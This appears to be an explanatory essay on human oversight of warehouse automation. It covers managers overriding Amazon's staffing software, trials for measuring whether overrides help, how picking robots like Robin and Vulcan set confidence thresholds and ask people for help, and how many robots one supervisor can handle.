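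One plausible explanation is that new products have short sales histories. A merchant may know that a popular car model is reaching the age when owners replace the brake pads, even if the pads' sales don't show it yet. The tool has plenty of data on a part that has sold for fifteen years, and a merchant who overrides it may be reluctant to drop a product that used to sell well.

A company that looks only at the average result of overrides could choose the wrong policy. Suppose 30 out of 100 overrides concern growing products and gain €40 each, while the other 70 lose €30 each. Together they lose €900, so the company might abolish overrides. If it allowed them only for growing products, it would gain €1,200.

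People left to decide when to override software may not limit their overrides to cases where overriding helps. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment with store managers, describes a "compliance trap". Managers deviated most from the software's recommendations when these were most precise, and were more likely to follow them when they were least precise and the managers' own judgement would have been most valuable. They postponed orders that the software recommended, rushed to place orders that it didn't, and tended to inflate the quantities. The paper suggests that managers trust themselves when demand seems easy to predict and turn to the software when the task seems hard. If this pattern is common, a company should not take a low override rate in a chaotic week as a sign that the software is working well.

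*Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a field experiment on demand forecasting in retail. People complemented the software's forecasts most effectively when the time horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and were least likely to help when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. This seems to conflict with the idea that human judgement is most useful when the software is least precise.

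The findings may be compatible, because a forecast can be uncertain for two reasons. Demand for umbrellas may jump from day to day because of showers that nobody can foresee, in which case a manager who changes the forecast only adds a guess. But demand may also be about to jump because a competitor has run out of umbrellas. The software's forecast will then be poor, and a manager who has heard the news can improve it. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* gives supplier strikes, weather events and competitors' supply problems as examples of such knowledge. A manager who wants to override the software should therefore be able to name a fact it lacks, rather than rely on a sense that the week will be difficult.

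All of this evidence comes from retailers. A store manager may order for next week, but warehouse decisions, such as how many cartons to bring down from a high rack or how many people to send to packing, often have to be made within minutes. If Revilla and colleagues' result carries over, people should add little to such short-range forecasts in ordinary conditions, though they could still add a lot when they can see that a conveyor has stopped.

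### Amazon's staffing software

Amazon's managers once used Excel and intuition to work out how many people each station needed. From about 2014, the company flew its spreadsheet experts to Seattle, where engineers turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow, as Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021. An early version recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another.

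In spring 2019, executives told managers at BFI4, a large Amazon warehouse in Kent, near Seattle, to rely on recommendations from the AutoFlow software, which refreshed every 15 minutes. Managers could override the software if they saw something go wrong, but executives mostly wanted them not to. Evan Shobe, who ran the shipping department and later the whole site, recalled the early message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it". He believed his team would do better than the software and found the policy hard to accept.

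At first AutoFlow overreacted to modest changes in demand, and workers lost time moving to new stations and back a couple of hours later. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the software improved, and that Amazon replaced the troubleshooters at each warehouse with staff in Tempe, Arizona, who can monitor several sites at once. The article gives no before-and-after figures, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the managers' restraint. Engineers might have learned as much if managers had held back for a month instead of a year.

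In June 2026, Business Insider reported on a newer system, Full Facility Load Balancing, using internal Amazon documents. It recalculates staffing about every three minutes and recommends moving workers from overstaffed areas to busier ones. According to *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*, Dagens PS's Swedish account of the article, the system uses package volumes, forecasts and other operating data, and Amazon planned to introduce it at all its robotic distribution centres in North America that year.

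The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon disputes these numbers and says they came from hypothetical models rather than measured productivity, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). The projection works out to about $28 an hour, which looks like the cost of an hour's labour, so the two figures are probably one estimate in different units. The savings would be real only if managers followed the recommendations and the company could turn scattered idle minutes into fewer paid hours.

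Business Insider's second article, in July, described managers who were not following the recommendations. The fullest account of it, *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家, names DOPLERS, which calculates staffing plans, and Right Link Station, which automatically records when support workers check in, besides Full Facility Load Balancing. These systems began as aids for managers, but some managers ignored the recommendations, asked engineers to turn off the automatic controls or found ways around them. Amazon's planners concluded that good recommendations were necessary but would not change old habits without enforcement. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes one planning document: "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026". The company's roadmap included limits on how far managers could depart from the software,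 and its measures of success for 2026 included fewer manual changes to staffing.

Some managers complained that the software recommended staff cuts in response to brief lulls in package volume. If a worker needs six minutes to leave one station and start at another, moving there and back takes 12 minutes. Leaving the worker idle during a ten-minute lull wastes at most ten minutes, so the move loses more time than it saves, even if the other station is busy. During an hour's lull, the move is clearly worthwhile. The software has to predict how long a lull will last from the first few minutes of data. It recalculates five times as often as AutoFlow did in 2019, so it can detect a real change sooner, but it also has more chances to react to a false one. Engineers could make it wait until four calculations in a row agree, but it would then respond about ten minutes later.

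Managers also said that the software pulled workers away from urgent areas and prevented managers from reassigning idle workers. Some workers could not accept new tasks while the systems synchronised. One manager reported that the staffing changes left packages circulating through the building when workers should have processed them the first time. If so, this is a serious fault, because these packages take up conveyor space and labour more than once.

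In another complaint, a manager asked whether the software understood that Henry, who is six foot three and weighs 250 pounds, was "way better at chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67, under five foot and under 100 pounds. Software that treats all workers as interchangeable may well send the wrong person to a physically demanding job. But the manager relied on age and size, which are crude and possibly unfair measures of how well somebody does the work. It might be better to give the software each worker's training, medical restrictions and results at particular tasks, if the law on automated decisions about workers allows it.

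Some of the managers wanted to keep more people in their own areas to maintain productivity there, so their overrides did not always reflect better knowledge. Internal documents also described overstaffing, exploited loopholes and changes to time records that hid working hours. A packing manager who keeps five spare people can stay ahead while sorting falls behind, and her override will look successful if the company measures only packing. Van Donselaar and colleagues had raised the same possibility in supermarkets, where managers' incentives might differ from the cost that the software is designed to minimise.

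Amazon called the premise of the July story incorrect. It said it was piloting the tools at a small number of US sites to give managers better information, and managers still made the final staffing decisions. It said the cited planning document was an early one, and that the Slack channel included only a few managers, whose comments did not reflect the technology's current state. It also said the reported problems were not widespread or persistent.

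Amazon's reply and the leaked plans can both be accurate, since managers may have the last word during a pilot even if planners intend to limit it later. The reports also describe at least one brief test of enforcement. Shortly after it began, a warehouse manager asked for it to be turned off at once and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to turn it off temporarily. The warehouse manager prevailed, which supports Amazon's account, but had to ask someone else to act. That is a weaker power than rejecting a recommendation directly, because workers may follow a bad instruction while the manager waits for an answer.

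### What overrides hide

El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* reports that one of the internal documents argued that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. The argument has some merit, because an override removes the evidence of what would otherwise have happened. Suppose the software recommends moving five people from packing to sorting, and the manager refuses. If packing then finishes on time, she may conclude that she was right. But packing might have finished on time without those five people, who might also have cleared the backlog in sorting.

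Judging the software only by the recommendations that managers followed can make it look better or worse than it is, depending on which ones they rejected. For example, software that makes 80 good recommendations and 20 bad ones is right 80% of the time. If managers reject 15 of the bad ones and ten of the good ones, they follow 75, of which 70 are good, so the software appears to be right 93% of the time. If they instead reject 30 good ones because they want to keep their staff, they follow 70, of which 50 are good, and the software appears to be right only 71% of the time.

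Staffing software poses a further difficulty because one override affects the next recommendation. When the packing manager keeps her five people, the software has to plan the next three minutes with fewer people in sorting than expected. If she also hides hours in the time records, both the software's data and the company's measure of success will be wrong. A fair test of the whole system needs some periods in which managers follow nearly all of its recommendations.

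But if the company permanently stops managers from overriding the software, it will have no record of what they would have done or whether it would have worked better. It might learn that the building handles 50,000 packages a shift under the software's direction, but not that managers could have handled 52,000. A comparison from 2026 may also be of little use for the same building after new conveyors arrive in 2028.

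A company can check a forecast's accuracy without requiring managers to follow it. If the software forecasts 6,000 packages between two and three o'clock, somebody can count how many arrive, however the manager assigns her staff. This also works for demand forecasts. According to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) used data from 30 million daily forecasts for individual products and stores to study planners' changes to AI forecasts in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*. If a company keeps both the original forecast and the planner's revision, it can later compare each with actual sales. The comparison is less reliable when a product sells out, because the sales records then show how much stock the store had rather than how much customers wanted.

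Alibaba's experiment is also a counterexample to Amazon's argument. Packers could reject both algorithms, and some did, but random assignment still let Sun and colleagues measure how much the new algorithm helped in practice. When staff will keep overriding the software, that measure is often more useful to a company than an estimate of how the software would perform if they always followed it.

### Trials that measure the value of overrides

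A company can find out what happens when managers comply by making the recommendations binding for randomly chosen periods. For staffing, a period should probably be a whole shift, because a bad decision at two o'clock may not cause a backlog until four. Before each week begins, the company randomly selects the shifts on which managers must follow the software. On the other shifts, managers can override it, but the software still records its recommendations. The company then compares the two kinds of shift on labour hours per 1,000 packages, missed lorry departures and injuries. It measures these across the whole building so that an improvement in one department doesn't hide problems it causes in another.

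Managers must keep the power to stop the software during binding shifts if it creates a danger or a serious backlog. Shifts in which they stop it should still count as binding in the analysis, because dropping them would remove the software's worst results and make it look better than it was. A backlog can also carry over from one shift to the next, so the company might leave the first hour of each shift out of the productivity comparison.

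Such a trial need not last long. Say labour hours per 1,000 packages typically vary by 5% between shifts (the standard deviation), and the company wants to detect a difference of 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of shifts needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (5 ÷ 2)² = 98

At two shifts a day, the 196 shifts take 14 weeks. If comparing similar shifts, such as one Monday night with another, reduces the variation to 3%, the company needs only 36 shifts in each group, which takes about five weeks. Detecting a change in rare events such as injuries would take much longer, so a short trial can't show that a system is safe.

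For small, reversible decisions, a company can test the value of overrides by randomly ignoring some of them. When a supervisor rejects a pallet's new location, the software could have a 90% chance of accepting the rejection and a 10% chance of moving the pallet anyway. After 1,000 attempted overrides, the company can compare about 900 cases in which the supervisor's decision stood with about 100 in which the pallet moved. Because the cases were split at random, the difference in average results estimates the average effect of an override. Supervisors should be told about the test in advance, and any rejection they make for safety reasons must always stand.

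A company with several warehouses can also compare sites. Suppose one site makes the recommendations binding and its labour falls from 20 hours per 1,000 packages to 19. Over the same months, a similar site that lets managers override them goes from 20.5 to 20. The first site improved by half an hour more, which may be due to enforcement. This holds only if both sites would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A new manager or a large customer at either site could produce the same difference, so the comparison is much stronger with ten sites randomly assigned to each policy. Amazon could do this during its pilots, although with only a few sites it would learn more by making the recommendations binding on randomly chosen shifts within each building.

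These comparisons don't show why an override helped or did harm. To find out, the company can ask managers to record a reason for each override, then check that reason afterwards. According to Newmoney, a Greek business site, Amazon already plans to track every departure from the algorithm's recommendations. Counting departures will show which managers disagree with the software most often, but not which of them are right. The table gives invented examples of reasons and checks for a staffing system.

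| Manager's reason | What to check afterwards | What to change if the reason was sound |
|---|---|---|
| The lull will be brief | Whether volume recovered within 20 minutes | Make the software wait longer before it proposes a move |
| The worker is unsuited to the task | Training, medical restrictions and past results at that task | Add the missing information to the worker's record |
| A late lorry is about to arrive | When it arrived, and whether unloading needed the extra people | Connect the software to the lorry's arrival time |
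| The area needs more people than the software allows | Whether a backlog formed there, and whether another area ran short | Correct the work rates that the software assumes |

The list should be short enough to use in a few seconds, with room for a comment. If it has thirty entries, busy managers will pick the first one. A manager who wants to keep spare staff can also choose "brief lull" every time, so the company has to check the reason against the package counts. If volume recovered within 20 minutes in 150 of 200 such cases, the managers have found a fault that engineers can fix. If it recovered in only 20, the managers are probably misjudging the lulls.

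Companies should also check whether some people override better than others. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. The measurement problem is similar, because nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved on release. Using methods designed for such gaps, the researchers found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Bail decisions are very different from staffing decisions, so the proportions may not carry over to warehouses, but an average across all managers could hide a minority whose overrides improve on the software's decisions.

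Finding that minority takes more data than a company might expect. If each of BFI4's 110 salaried managers overrides the software 20 times, with an even chance of being right each time, about six of them will be right at least 14 times by luck alone. Giving those six more freedom would reward luck. The company could instead pick the managers with the best results in one quarter and check whether they also do better than the software in the next.

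## How does a robot know when to ask a person for help?

A manager can decide when to override staffing software, but a robot arm that makes 600 picks an hour works too fast for anyone to supervise it that way. Its own software has to recognise a pick that is likely to fail and pass it to a person. The software can estimate the chance of success before the arm reaches for the item, and check the result afterwards.

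### One pick, from image to outcome

Amazon has published detailed papers on Robin, a robotic arm that lifts parcels one at a time from a pile on a conveyor belt and places each on a mobile robot. The arm's tool has eight suction cups, which the software can switch on separately.

A pick begins when a pile arrives and the belt stops. Cameras record the colours and depth of the scene, and a neural network outlines each parcel and labels its material, such as a rigid box or a soft plastic bag. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) explain in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* that the software then finds candidate grips by fitting the largest possible ellipse inside each outline and looking up a stored set of grips for an ellipse of that size. Each grip turns the tool to a different angle and puts as many suction cups as possible on the parcel. This method is fast,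 but occasionally none of the stored grips is usable even though a good grip exists.

A success predictor gives each grip a score between 0 and 1. The software ranks the parcels by their best grip, then ranks the grips on each parcel. It works down the list, checking whether the arm can reach each grip without hitting anything, and the arm attempts the first one that passes. There isn't time to check every grip, so a good ranking matters. After the attempt, the process starts again with a new image. If no grip passes, the belt brings the next pile.

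Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, trained the predictor on 335,226 successful picks and 59,646 failed ones from Amazon sites. Failures are rare in normal operation, so the researchers included extra ones. The predictor uses measurements taken from the images, such as the parcel's height, the flatness of its surface, the number of active cups and how squarely they meet the surface. It combines these using decision trees, which run quickly and make it easier to find out why a pick failed.

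The researchers tested the predictor by measuring how often it rated a randomly chosen successful grip higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would score 50%. The version trained on the main dataset scored 75.5% for grips near the centre of a parcel, compared with 57% for a neural network that used only colour images. The predictor was useful for ranking grips, but it still often rated a failed grip above a successful one.

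Engineers previously wrote the ranking rules by hand. One rule was to take the highest parcel first, but the highest point may be the corner of a parcel that is mostly buried. Another was to take the largest first, but smaller parcels may lie on top of it. Amazon compared six methods across its fleet, with about 1.16 million picks each. The best hand-written rules succeeded in 92.28% of picks and the best learned ranking in 93.73%, a drop in failures from 77 to 63 per 1,000 picks.

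In a smaller test of about 180,000 picks, a learned ranking raised the success rate from 95.02% to 96.20%. The researchers also report 98% success over more than 200 million picks in ordinary production. The three tests used different conditions, so the improvement within each comparison is more informative than any single success rate.

Those results date from 2023. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) goes further, describing software that adjusts a grip's position and rotation to raise its predicted score. Over two million picks in test cells resembling Robin's, the rate of missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%. The arm could retry if the parcel stayed on the belt, but a parcel that fell outside it needed a person. The software still found no feasible grip in about 4.5% of cases, which made this more than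 twice as common as a missed pick.

In the 2023 design, the arm tries the available grip with the highest score first, even if that score is low. To know when to ask for help, the robot also needs a rule for when the best available grip isn't good enough.

### How Vulcan hands an item to a worker

Vulcan, Amazon's robot with a sense of touch, has a harder job than Robin because it must take one particular item out of a crowded fabric compartment with elastic bands across the front. When Amazon announced Vulcan in May 2025, it said the robot could handle about 75% of the types of item the company stores and could "ask a human partner to tag in". The handover mostly happens between workstations, not with a worker standing next to the arm.

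In *Vulcan Pick*, Park, Kulick and colleagues describe a first check before the shelf reaches the robot. Cameras elsewhere in the warehouse photograph the compartments, and software uses the images and stock records to predict whether the arm could identify and grip the item. If not, the request goes straight to a workstation where a person picks the item by hand.

If the item passes, a mobile robot brings the shelf to Vulcan. One arm hooks the elastic bands out of the way. If it can't open them after a set number of attempts, the system sends the request to a manual station. The software generates about 1,000 candidate grips per object for the second arm and discards those that risk a collision or touching another item. If a pressure sensor shows that the suction cup hasn't taken hold, the arm may try up to three more times. A camera tracks the items ten times a second, and if a neighbouring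 item is about to come out too, the arm puts it back.

Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) gives the paper's figures for January to March 2025. The robot was assigned 6,561 requests, tried to extract the item in 5,157 and succeeded in 4,690, which is 90.9% of attempts but only 71.5% of requests. About 19.4% of requests went to people because the robot couldn't deal with the bands or plan a pick.

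Each late handover requires a mobile robot to take the whole shelf to a manual station, which adds to the traffic on the floor. The researchers therefore want the first check to identify more of the unsuitable items. A stricter check would also send people some items that the robot could have picked, and a company could miss this if it looked only at the robot's success rate. The system is designed to take up to 80% of customer requests. If it received that share and completed 71.5% of them, it would do about 57% of the picking, and people would do the rest.

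Vulcan may have improved since early 2025. It was working in Spokane and Hamburg in October 2026, and Amazon planned to expand its use in 2027, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026).

### Choosing a confidence threshold

A system with a confidence threshold must ask for help or decline to act when its estimated chance of success falls below that threshold. A higher threshold prevents more errors, but the robot does less work alone. Suppose the best available grips for 1,000 picks fall into four groups, and the predictor estimates their chances of success accurately.

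| Predicted success | Picks | Failures if the arm attempts them all |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 6 |
| 95% | 240 | 12 |
| 80% | 100 | 20 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 |

Without a threshold, the arm would fail 68 times. At a threshold of 70%, it asks for help with the last group, and at 90%, with the last two. Suppose each request costs €0.50 in delay and a person's time, and that the person always solves the problem.

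| Threshold | Requests | Failures | Total cost if a failure costs €2 | Total cost if a failure costs €5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 38 | €106 | €220 |
| 90% | 160 | 18 | €116 | €170 |

Raising the threshold adds 100 requests, which cost €50, and prevents 20 failures. It is therefore worthwhile if a failure costs more than €2.50. For a single pick, let s be the predicted chance of success, F the cost of a failure and H the cost of help. Asking for help pays when

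(1 − s) × F > H, or s < 1 − H ÷ F

If asking for help costs €0.50, the robot should ask when its estimated chance of a successful pick is below 75% for an item that costs €2 to drop, 90% for one that costs €5 and 97.5% for one that costs €20. The same arm should ask more readily with a glass bottle of perfume than with a plastic bottle of shampoo. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for approval steps, except that the software estimates the chance of error for each pick, so a person sees only the doubtful ones.

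A failure does less harm if the robot notices it in time. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon robot that puts items into the same kind of fabric compartment. It pushes the existing items aside with a metal plank, measures the gap by touch and compares it with the width of the new item. If the gap is too narrow, the robot keeps hold of the item and returns it to a rack to try again later. Of 100,000 attempts, 85.9% succeeded and 9.3% ended with the item safely in the gripper. In the other 4.8%, something went wrong, usually an item falling to the floor. A check like this lets a company set a lower threshold, because most failures then only delay the item.

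The stowing robot also continued when it might have done better to stop. In 4.8% of attempts, it failed to clear the elastic bands completely but carried on, because 60% of these attempts still succeeded and the extra time was only one to four seconds. But these attempts caused 19% of the 3,767 cases of dropped items. If the 4.8% applies to the same 100,000 attempts, about 15% of attempts with uncleared bands ended in a drop, compared with about 3% of the others. Hudson and colleagues say this behaviour needs to change as the system expands, and they are developing a model to decide when to abort.

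### When a 95% score is wrong

A predictor is calibrated if its scores match how often picks succeed. For example, 95% of the picks it rates 95% likely to succeed should succeed. To check this, an engineer groups past picks by score and counts the successes in each group. If only 880 of 1,000 picks rated 95% succeed, the predictor is overconfident.

A predictor can rank grips well without being calibrated. The Robin researchers added extra failures to the training data, so 15% of the training picks had failed, compared with 5.6% in one of the test sets. A model trained on such data will tend to give scores that are too low. If the extra failures were otherwise typical, a grip that the model scored at 85% would succeed about 94% of the time. The ranking wouldn't change, but an arm with a 90% threshold would ask for help with the 85% grip unnecessarily, unless engineers corrected the scores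 first.

Choosing the grip with the highest score can make a robot overconfident. If software scores hundreds of grips and each score is slightly wrong, the grip it chooses is often one whose score is too high. Engineers should compare scores with actual success rates on grips that the current software chose, because results from an older selection method would not show this effect.

Unfamiliar packaging can break calibration without visibly changing the scores. Suppose the shampoo's supplier introduces a refill pouch with a flat, smooth front. The predictor has learned that flat surfaces are easy to grip, so it rates the pouch at 95%. But the plastic creases under suction, air leaks in, and only 60% of the picks succeed. If 40 of the 240 picks in the 95% group are pouches, failures in that group rise from 12 to 26. With the threshold at 90%, total failures rise from 18 to 32, and the arm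 makes no extra requests for help. Raising the threshold to 96% would send the pouches to people, along with 200 other items that the arm usually picks successfully.

The company would do better to treat the packaging as new. The software could ask for help with the first 50 pouches, or compare predicted and actual success for each product and raise the threshold for any product that does worse than predicted. It could also run several predictors and ask for help when they disagree. Robin's 2023 fleet test averaged the scores of five models, and Li and colleagues found informally that groups of models captured uncertainty well. However, five models that learned from the same boxes may all make the same mistake about a pouch.

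The equipment can also change while the packaging stays the same. Li and colleagues traced a sizeable share of Robin's prediction errors to hardware problems, such as faulty suction cups, that the predictor didn't measure. If one arm succeeds in 88% of the picks given a 95% chance of success, while the arms beside it succeed in 95%, a technician should check its suction cups before anyone retrains the predictor.

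### Setting thresholds from past errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past errors to decide how many possible answers a system must keep. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots in a system called KnowNo. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability. If conformal prediction leaves only one step, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks the person for help.

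Suppose a robot arm is told to fetch the shampoo from a bin that contains several kinds, and the company wants the software's shortlist to include the right bottle at least 90% of the time. An engineer collects 99 past cases with known answers and notes the probability the model gave the right bottle in each. She sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and finds that the 90th is, say, 25%. The software then shortlists every bottle with a probability of at least 25%. If the model gives 90% to the bottle for dry hair and 10% to the one for oily hair, only the first is shortlisted, and the arm picks it. If the model gives them 55% and 45%, both are shortlisted, and the arm asks a person which one to pick.

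The method works because a new case of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking with the 99 old ones, so it has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, which keeps the right bottle on the list. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated for this. If the model is often confidently wrong, the right bottle has a low probability in more of the past cases, which lowers the cut-off and makes the arm ask more often.

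Even with a 90% guarantee, the arm can be wrong in more than 10% of the cases where it acts alone. Out of 1,000 cases, the list may omit the right bottle in 100. If the arm acts alone in 400 cases and all 100 omissions are among them, it will be wrong in a quarter of those 400. The guarantee is also an average over all products, so the list could include the right item 95% of the time for boxes and 60% of the time for pouches. And the guarantee covers only the choice of bottle, so the arm may still drop the right one.

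All of this assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. The cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A peak season, a new supplier or a moved lamp can break this assumption, and the formula doesn't detect when that happens. The company needs to keep collecting new cases, but if the arm hands every pick rated below 90% to a person, nobody learns whether the arm would have succeeded.

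As with overrides, the solution is to test a random sample. Hudson and colleagues report that, to collect training data, Amazon's stowing robot allowed tighter fits or chose its method at random up to 5% of the time. A warehouse operator could do the same with unbreakable goods by letting the arm attempt a small random share of the picks it would normally pass to a person.

### Noticing a failure during or after the attempt

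Some failures appear only once the arm is moving. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) developed an alarm that needs only recordings of successful movements. Software reduces the robot's observations and planned actions to a number that tends to rise when something unusual happens. Conformal prediction sets an alarm level that only a small share of successful movements should exceed.

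This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the system will catch failures. Suppose 60 of 1,000 picks fail, and the alarm catches half of them but also goes off in 5% of the 940 successful picks. A person receives 30 real alarms and 47 false ones, and the other 30 failures go unnoticed. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses the internal signals of general-purpose robot models and learns from failures as well as successes. The researchers tested it on tasks it wasn't trained on.

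A robot's control program may also report success only because the arm completed its movement. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) separates four questions: whether the program accepted the command, whether the movement ended, whether it had the intended physical effect, and whether the result is what the user wanted. In the paper's example, a robot reports that it has grasped a cup, but its wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The software then has the robot view the cup from another side and try a different grip.

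For the shampoo, a pressure reading can show that something is attached to the cup, a scale that it weighs about as much as one bottle, and a barcode scan that it is the right kind. Each check catches a mistake the previous one would miss. If the bottle is still in the bin, trying again is often faster than asking. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed in 93.6% of cases. But attempts are rarely independent, because a cup that leaks on a creased pouch will probably leak there again. The arm should therefore change its grip or angle between attempts, and the system should lower a pick's score after two failures.

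### What a useful request contains

Plus One Robotics sells both vision software for warehouse robots and remote assistance. The company says that when an arm cannot determine with confidence where to grip an item, it sends an image to a remote worker, called a crew chief, who shows it where. The arm then carries on. The company's description is not independent evidence of how often or how quickly the help works.

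Remote help suits problems that a person can solve by looking. For example, if the software detects two white envelopes as one large parcel, a worker can point to the edge between them. An image is much less useful if a suction cup has split, and no remote worker can pick up a bottle from the floor. The software should therefore choose whom to alert based on the problem, and if a parcel has fallen off the belt, it should directly alert somebody on site. If a person might be in the arm's path, the arm has to stop without waiting for an answer.

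If the arm has twice failed to lift a refill pouch, a useful request for help shows the current image with the pouch outlined and both failed grips marked, so that the worker doesn't suggest one of them again. It includes the pressure readings, because a slow leak suggests creased plastic and no suction at all suggests a missed contact or a faulty cup. It also needs a specific question, such as where to grip the pouch or which of two items is the right one. When the worker marks a new grip, the software still has to check it for collisions, since an overhead image may not show whether the arm can reach it.

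Like an agent's escalation, the request needs a deadline and a default action if nobody answers. At 600 picks an hour, an arm that waits 30 seconds loses five picks, so it should put the pouch aside if it can and continue with other items. The stowing robot can do this because its rack has 32 slots. If no answer arrives within, say, two minutes, the pouch could go to a manual station, or sooner if its lorry is about to leave. The arm should not treat a missed message as permission to try the doubtful grip, because it would then be most likely to act on its worst guesses when the remote workers were busiest.

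The company should record each request with the worker's answer and the result. If workers choose the arm's first-choice grip in 90 of 100 requests and it nearly always works, the threshold is too high and people are spending time on picks the arm could do alone. If the grips workers choose fail in 40 of 100 requests, help is worth less than the company assumed in its cost calculation, and the items in those requests should probably go to a manual station from the start.

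## How many machines can one person supervise?

A robot's request for help is useful only if somebody is free to answer it. Companies save labour by having one person supervise many robots, and researchers call the number of robots one person can manage the "fan-out". In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) calculate fan-out from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again.

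Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The division gives the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first works alone, and the added 1 is the first robot.

Suppose a picking cell (a robotic arm with its conveyor, bins and cameras) needs help every ten minutes, and each request takes 20 seconds to answer. The cell works alone for the other 580 seconds, so the fan-out is 580 ÷ 20 + 1 = 30. Crandall and colleagues call this an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. A supervisor with 30 cells would have to answer requests nonstop for the whole shift, with each request arriving just as she finished the last.

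### Why real capacity is lower

Interaction time tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) splits it into choosing which robot to help, recalling what that robot was doing, solving the problem and entering a command. A supervisor with 20 cells has more alerts to choose from than one with five, and more situations to keep apart. In Olsen and Wood's simulated search task, adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). *FleetScape* (2026) used their formula to choose the size of drone fleets for a study, and allowed the pilot five seconds per manual intervention to grasp the situation.

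People also attend to robots that don't need them. Olsen and Wood found that users redirected robots before the robots got stuck, and gave them short tasks because they didn't trust them with longer ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the time a robot can work alone from the time a person thinks it can. In that study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people managed. If each picking cell can run alone for ten minutes, a supervisor could manage 30 cells, but she can manage only 15 if she checks each one every five minutes.

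Robots may also have to wait for attention. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) studied this with simulated military drones. A drone might wait because its operator was busy with another one or hadn't noticed that it needed help. Including these waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting. Even a highly automated system that involved people only in exceptions lost 36%. Cuts of that size would reduce the 30 cells to 10 or 19. The loss may be smaller for a picking arm that sends a clear alert when it needs help, but an arm sends no alert when it makes a mistake with high confidence.

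### Twenty cells and one supervisor

Suppose the company gives the supervisor 20 cells. They make two requests a minute between them, which take 40 seconds to answer, so she is busy two-thirds of the time. She still can't answer every request at once, because some arrive while she is dealing with another. If requests arrive at random and some answers take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait, where b is the share of time she is busy:

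Average wait = 20 seconds × b ÷ (1 − b)

| Cells | Share of time busy | Average wait before she starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 67% | 40 seconds |
| 24 | 80% | 80 seconds |
| 27 | 90% | 3 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | Nearly 10 minutes |
| 30 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Going from 20 cells to 27 adds about a third to a supervisor's work but makes the average wait four and a half times as long. If every answer took exactly 20 seconds, the average waits would be half as long but would grow by the same factor. If choosing between alerts adds five seconds to each answer, a supervisor with 20 cells is busy 83% of the time, and the average wait rises from 40 seconds to just over two minutes.

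Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. That threshold would limit the supervisor to 21 cells.

Suppose a shampoo refill pouch, which creases under suction, arrives at all 20 cells and doubles the requests to four a minute. Each request takes the supervisor 20 seconds, so she can answer only three a minute. The backlog grows by one a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits ten minutes. If the cells send an item to a manual station after two minutes without an answer, those stations receive about 60 extra items an hour. If the arms stop until she answers, the queue stops growing eventually, but at most 15 of the 20 arms can be working at a time, because she restarts three a minute and each works for about five minutes before it needs her again.

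The supervisor may respond by answering faster. If she spends ten seconds on each request, and her answers work as well as before, she is again busy only two-thirds of the time. The easiest way to answer that quickly is to accept whatever grip the arm suggests. If one in five hurried answers then fails and comes back as a new request, she receives five requests a minute and is busy 83% of the time, even though her average response time has improved.

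### Why averages mislead

A company that staffs for the average intervention rate can have too few people even if it has measured that rate correctly. Suppose the 20 cells together make one request a minute for six hours of a shift and five a minute for the other two, when a promotion brings in unfamiliar goods. The average is still two a minute, so the supervisor appears to be busy 67% of the time. But the backlog reaches 240 requests by the end of the two busy hours, and if none of them expire, she needs another two hours to clear it.

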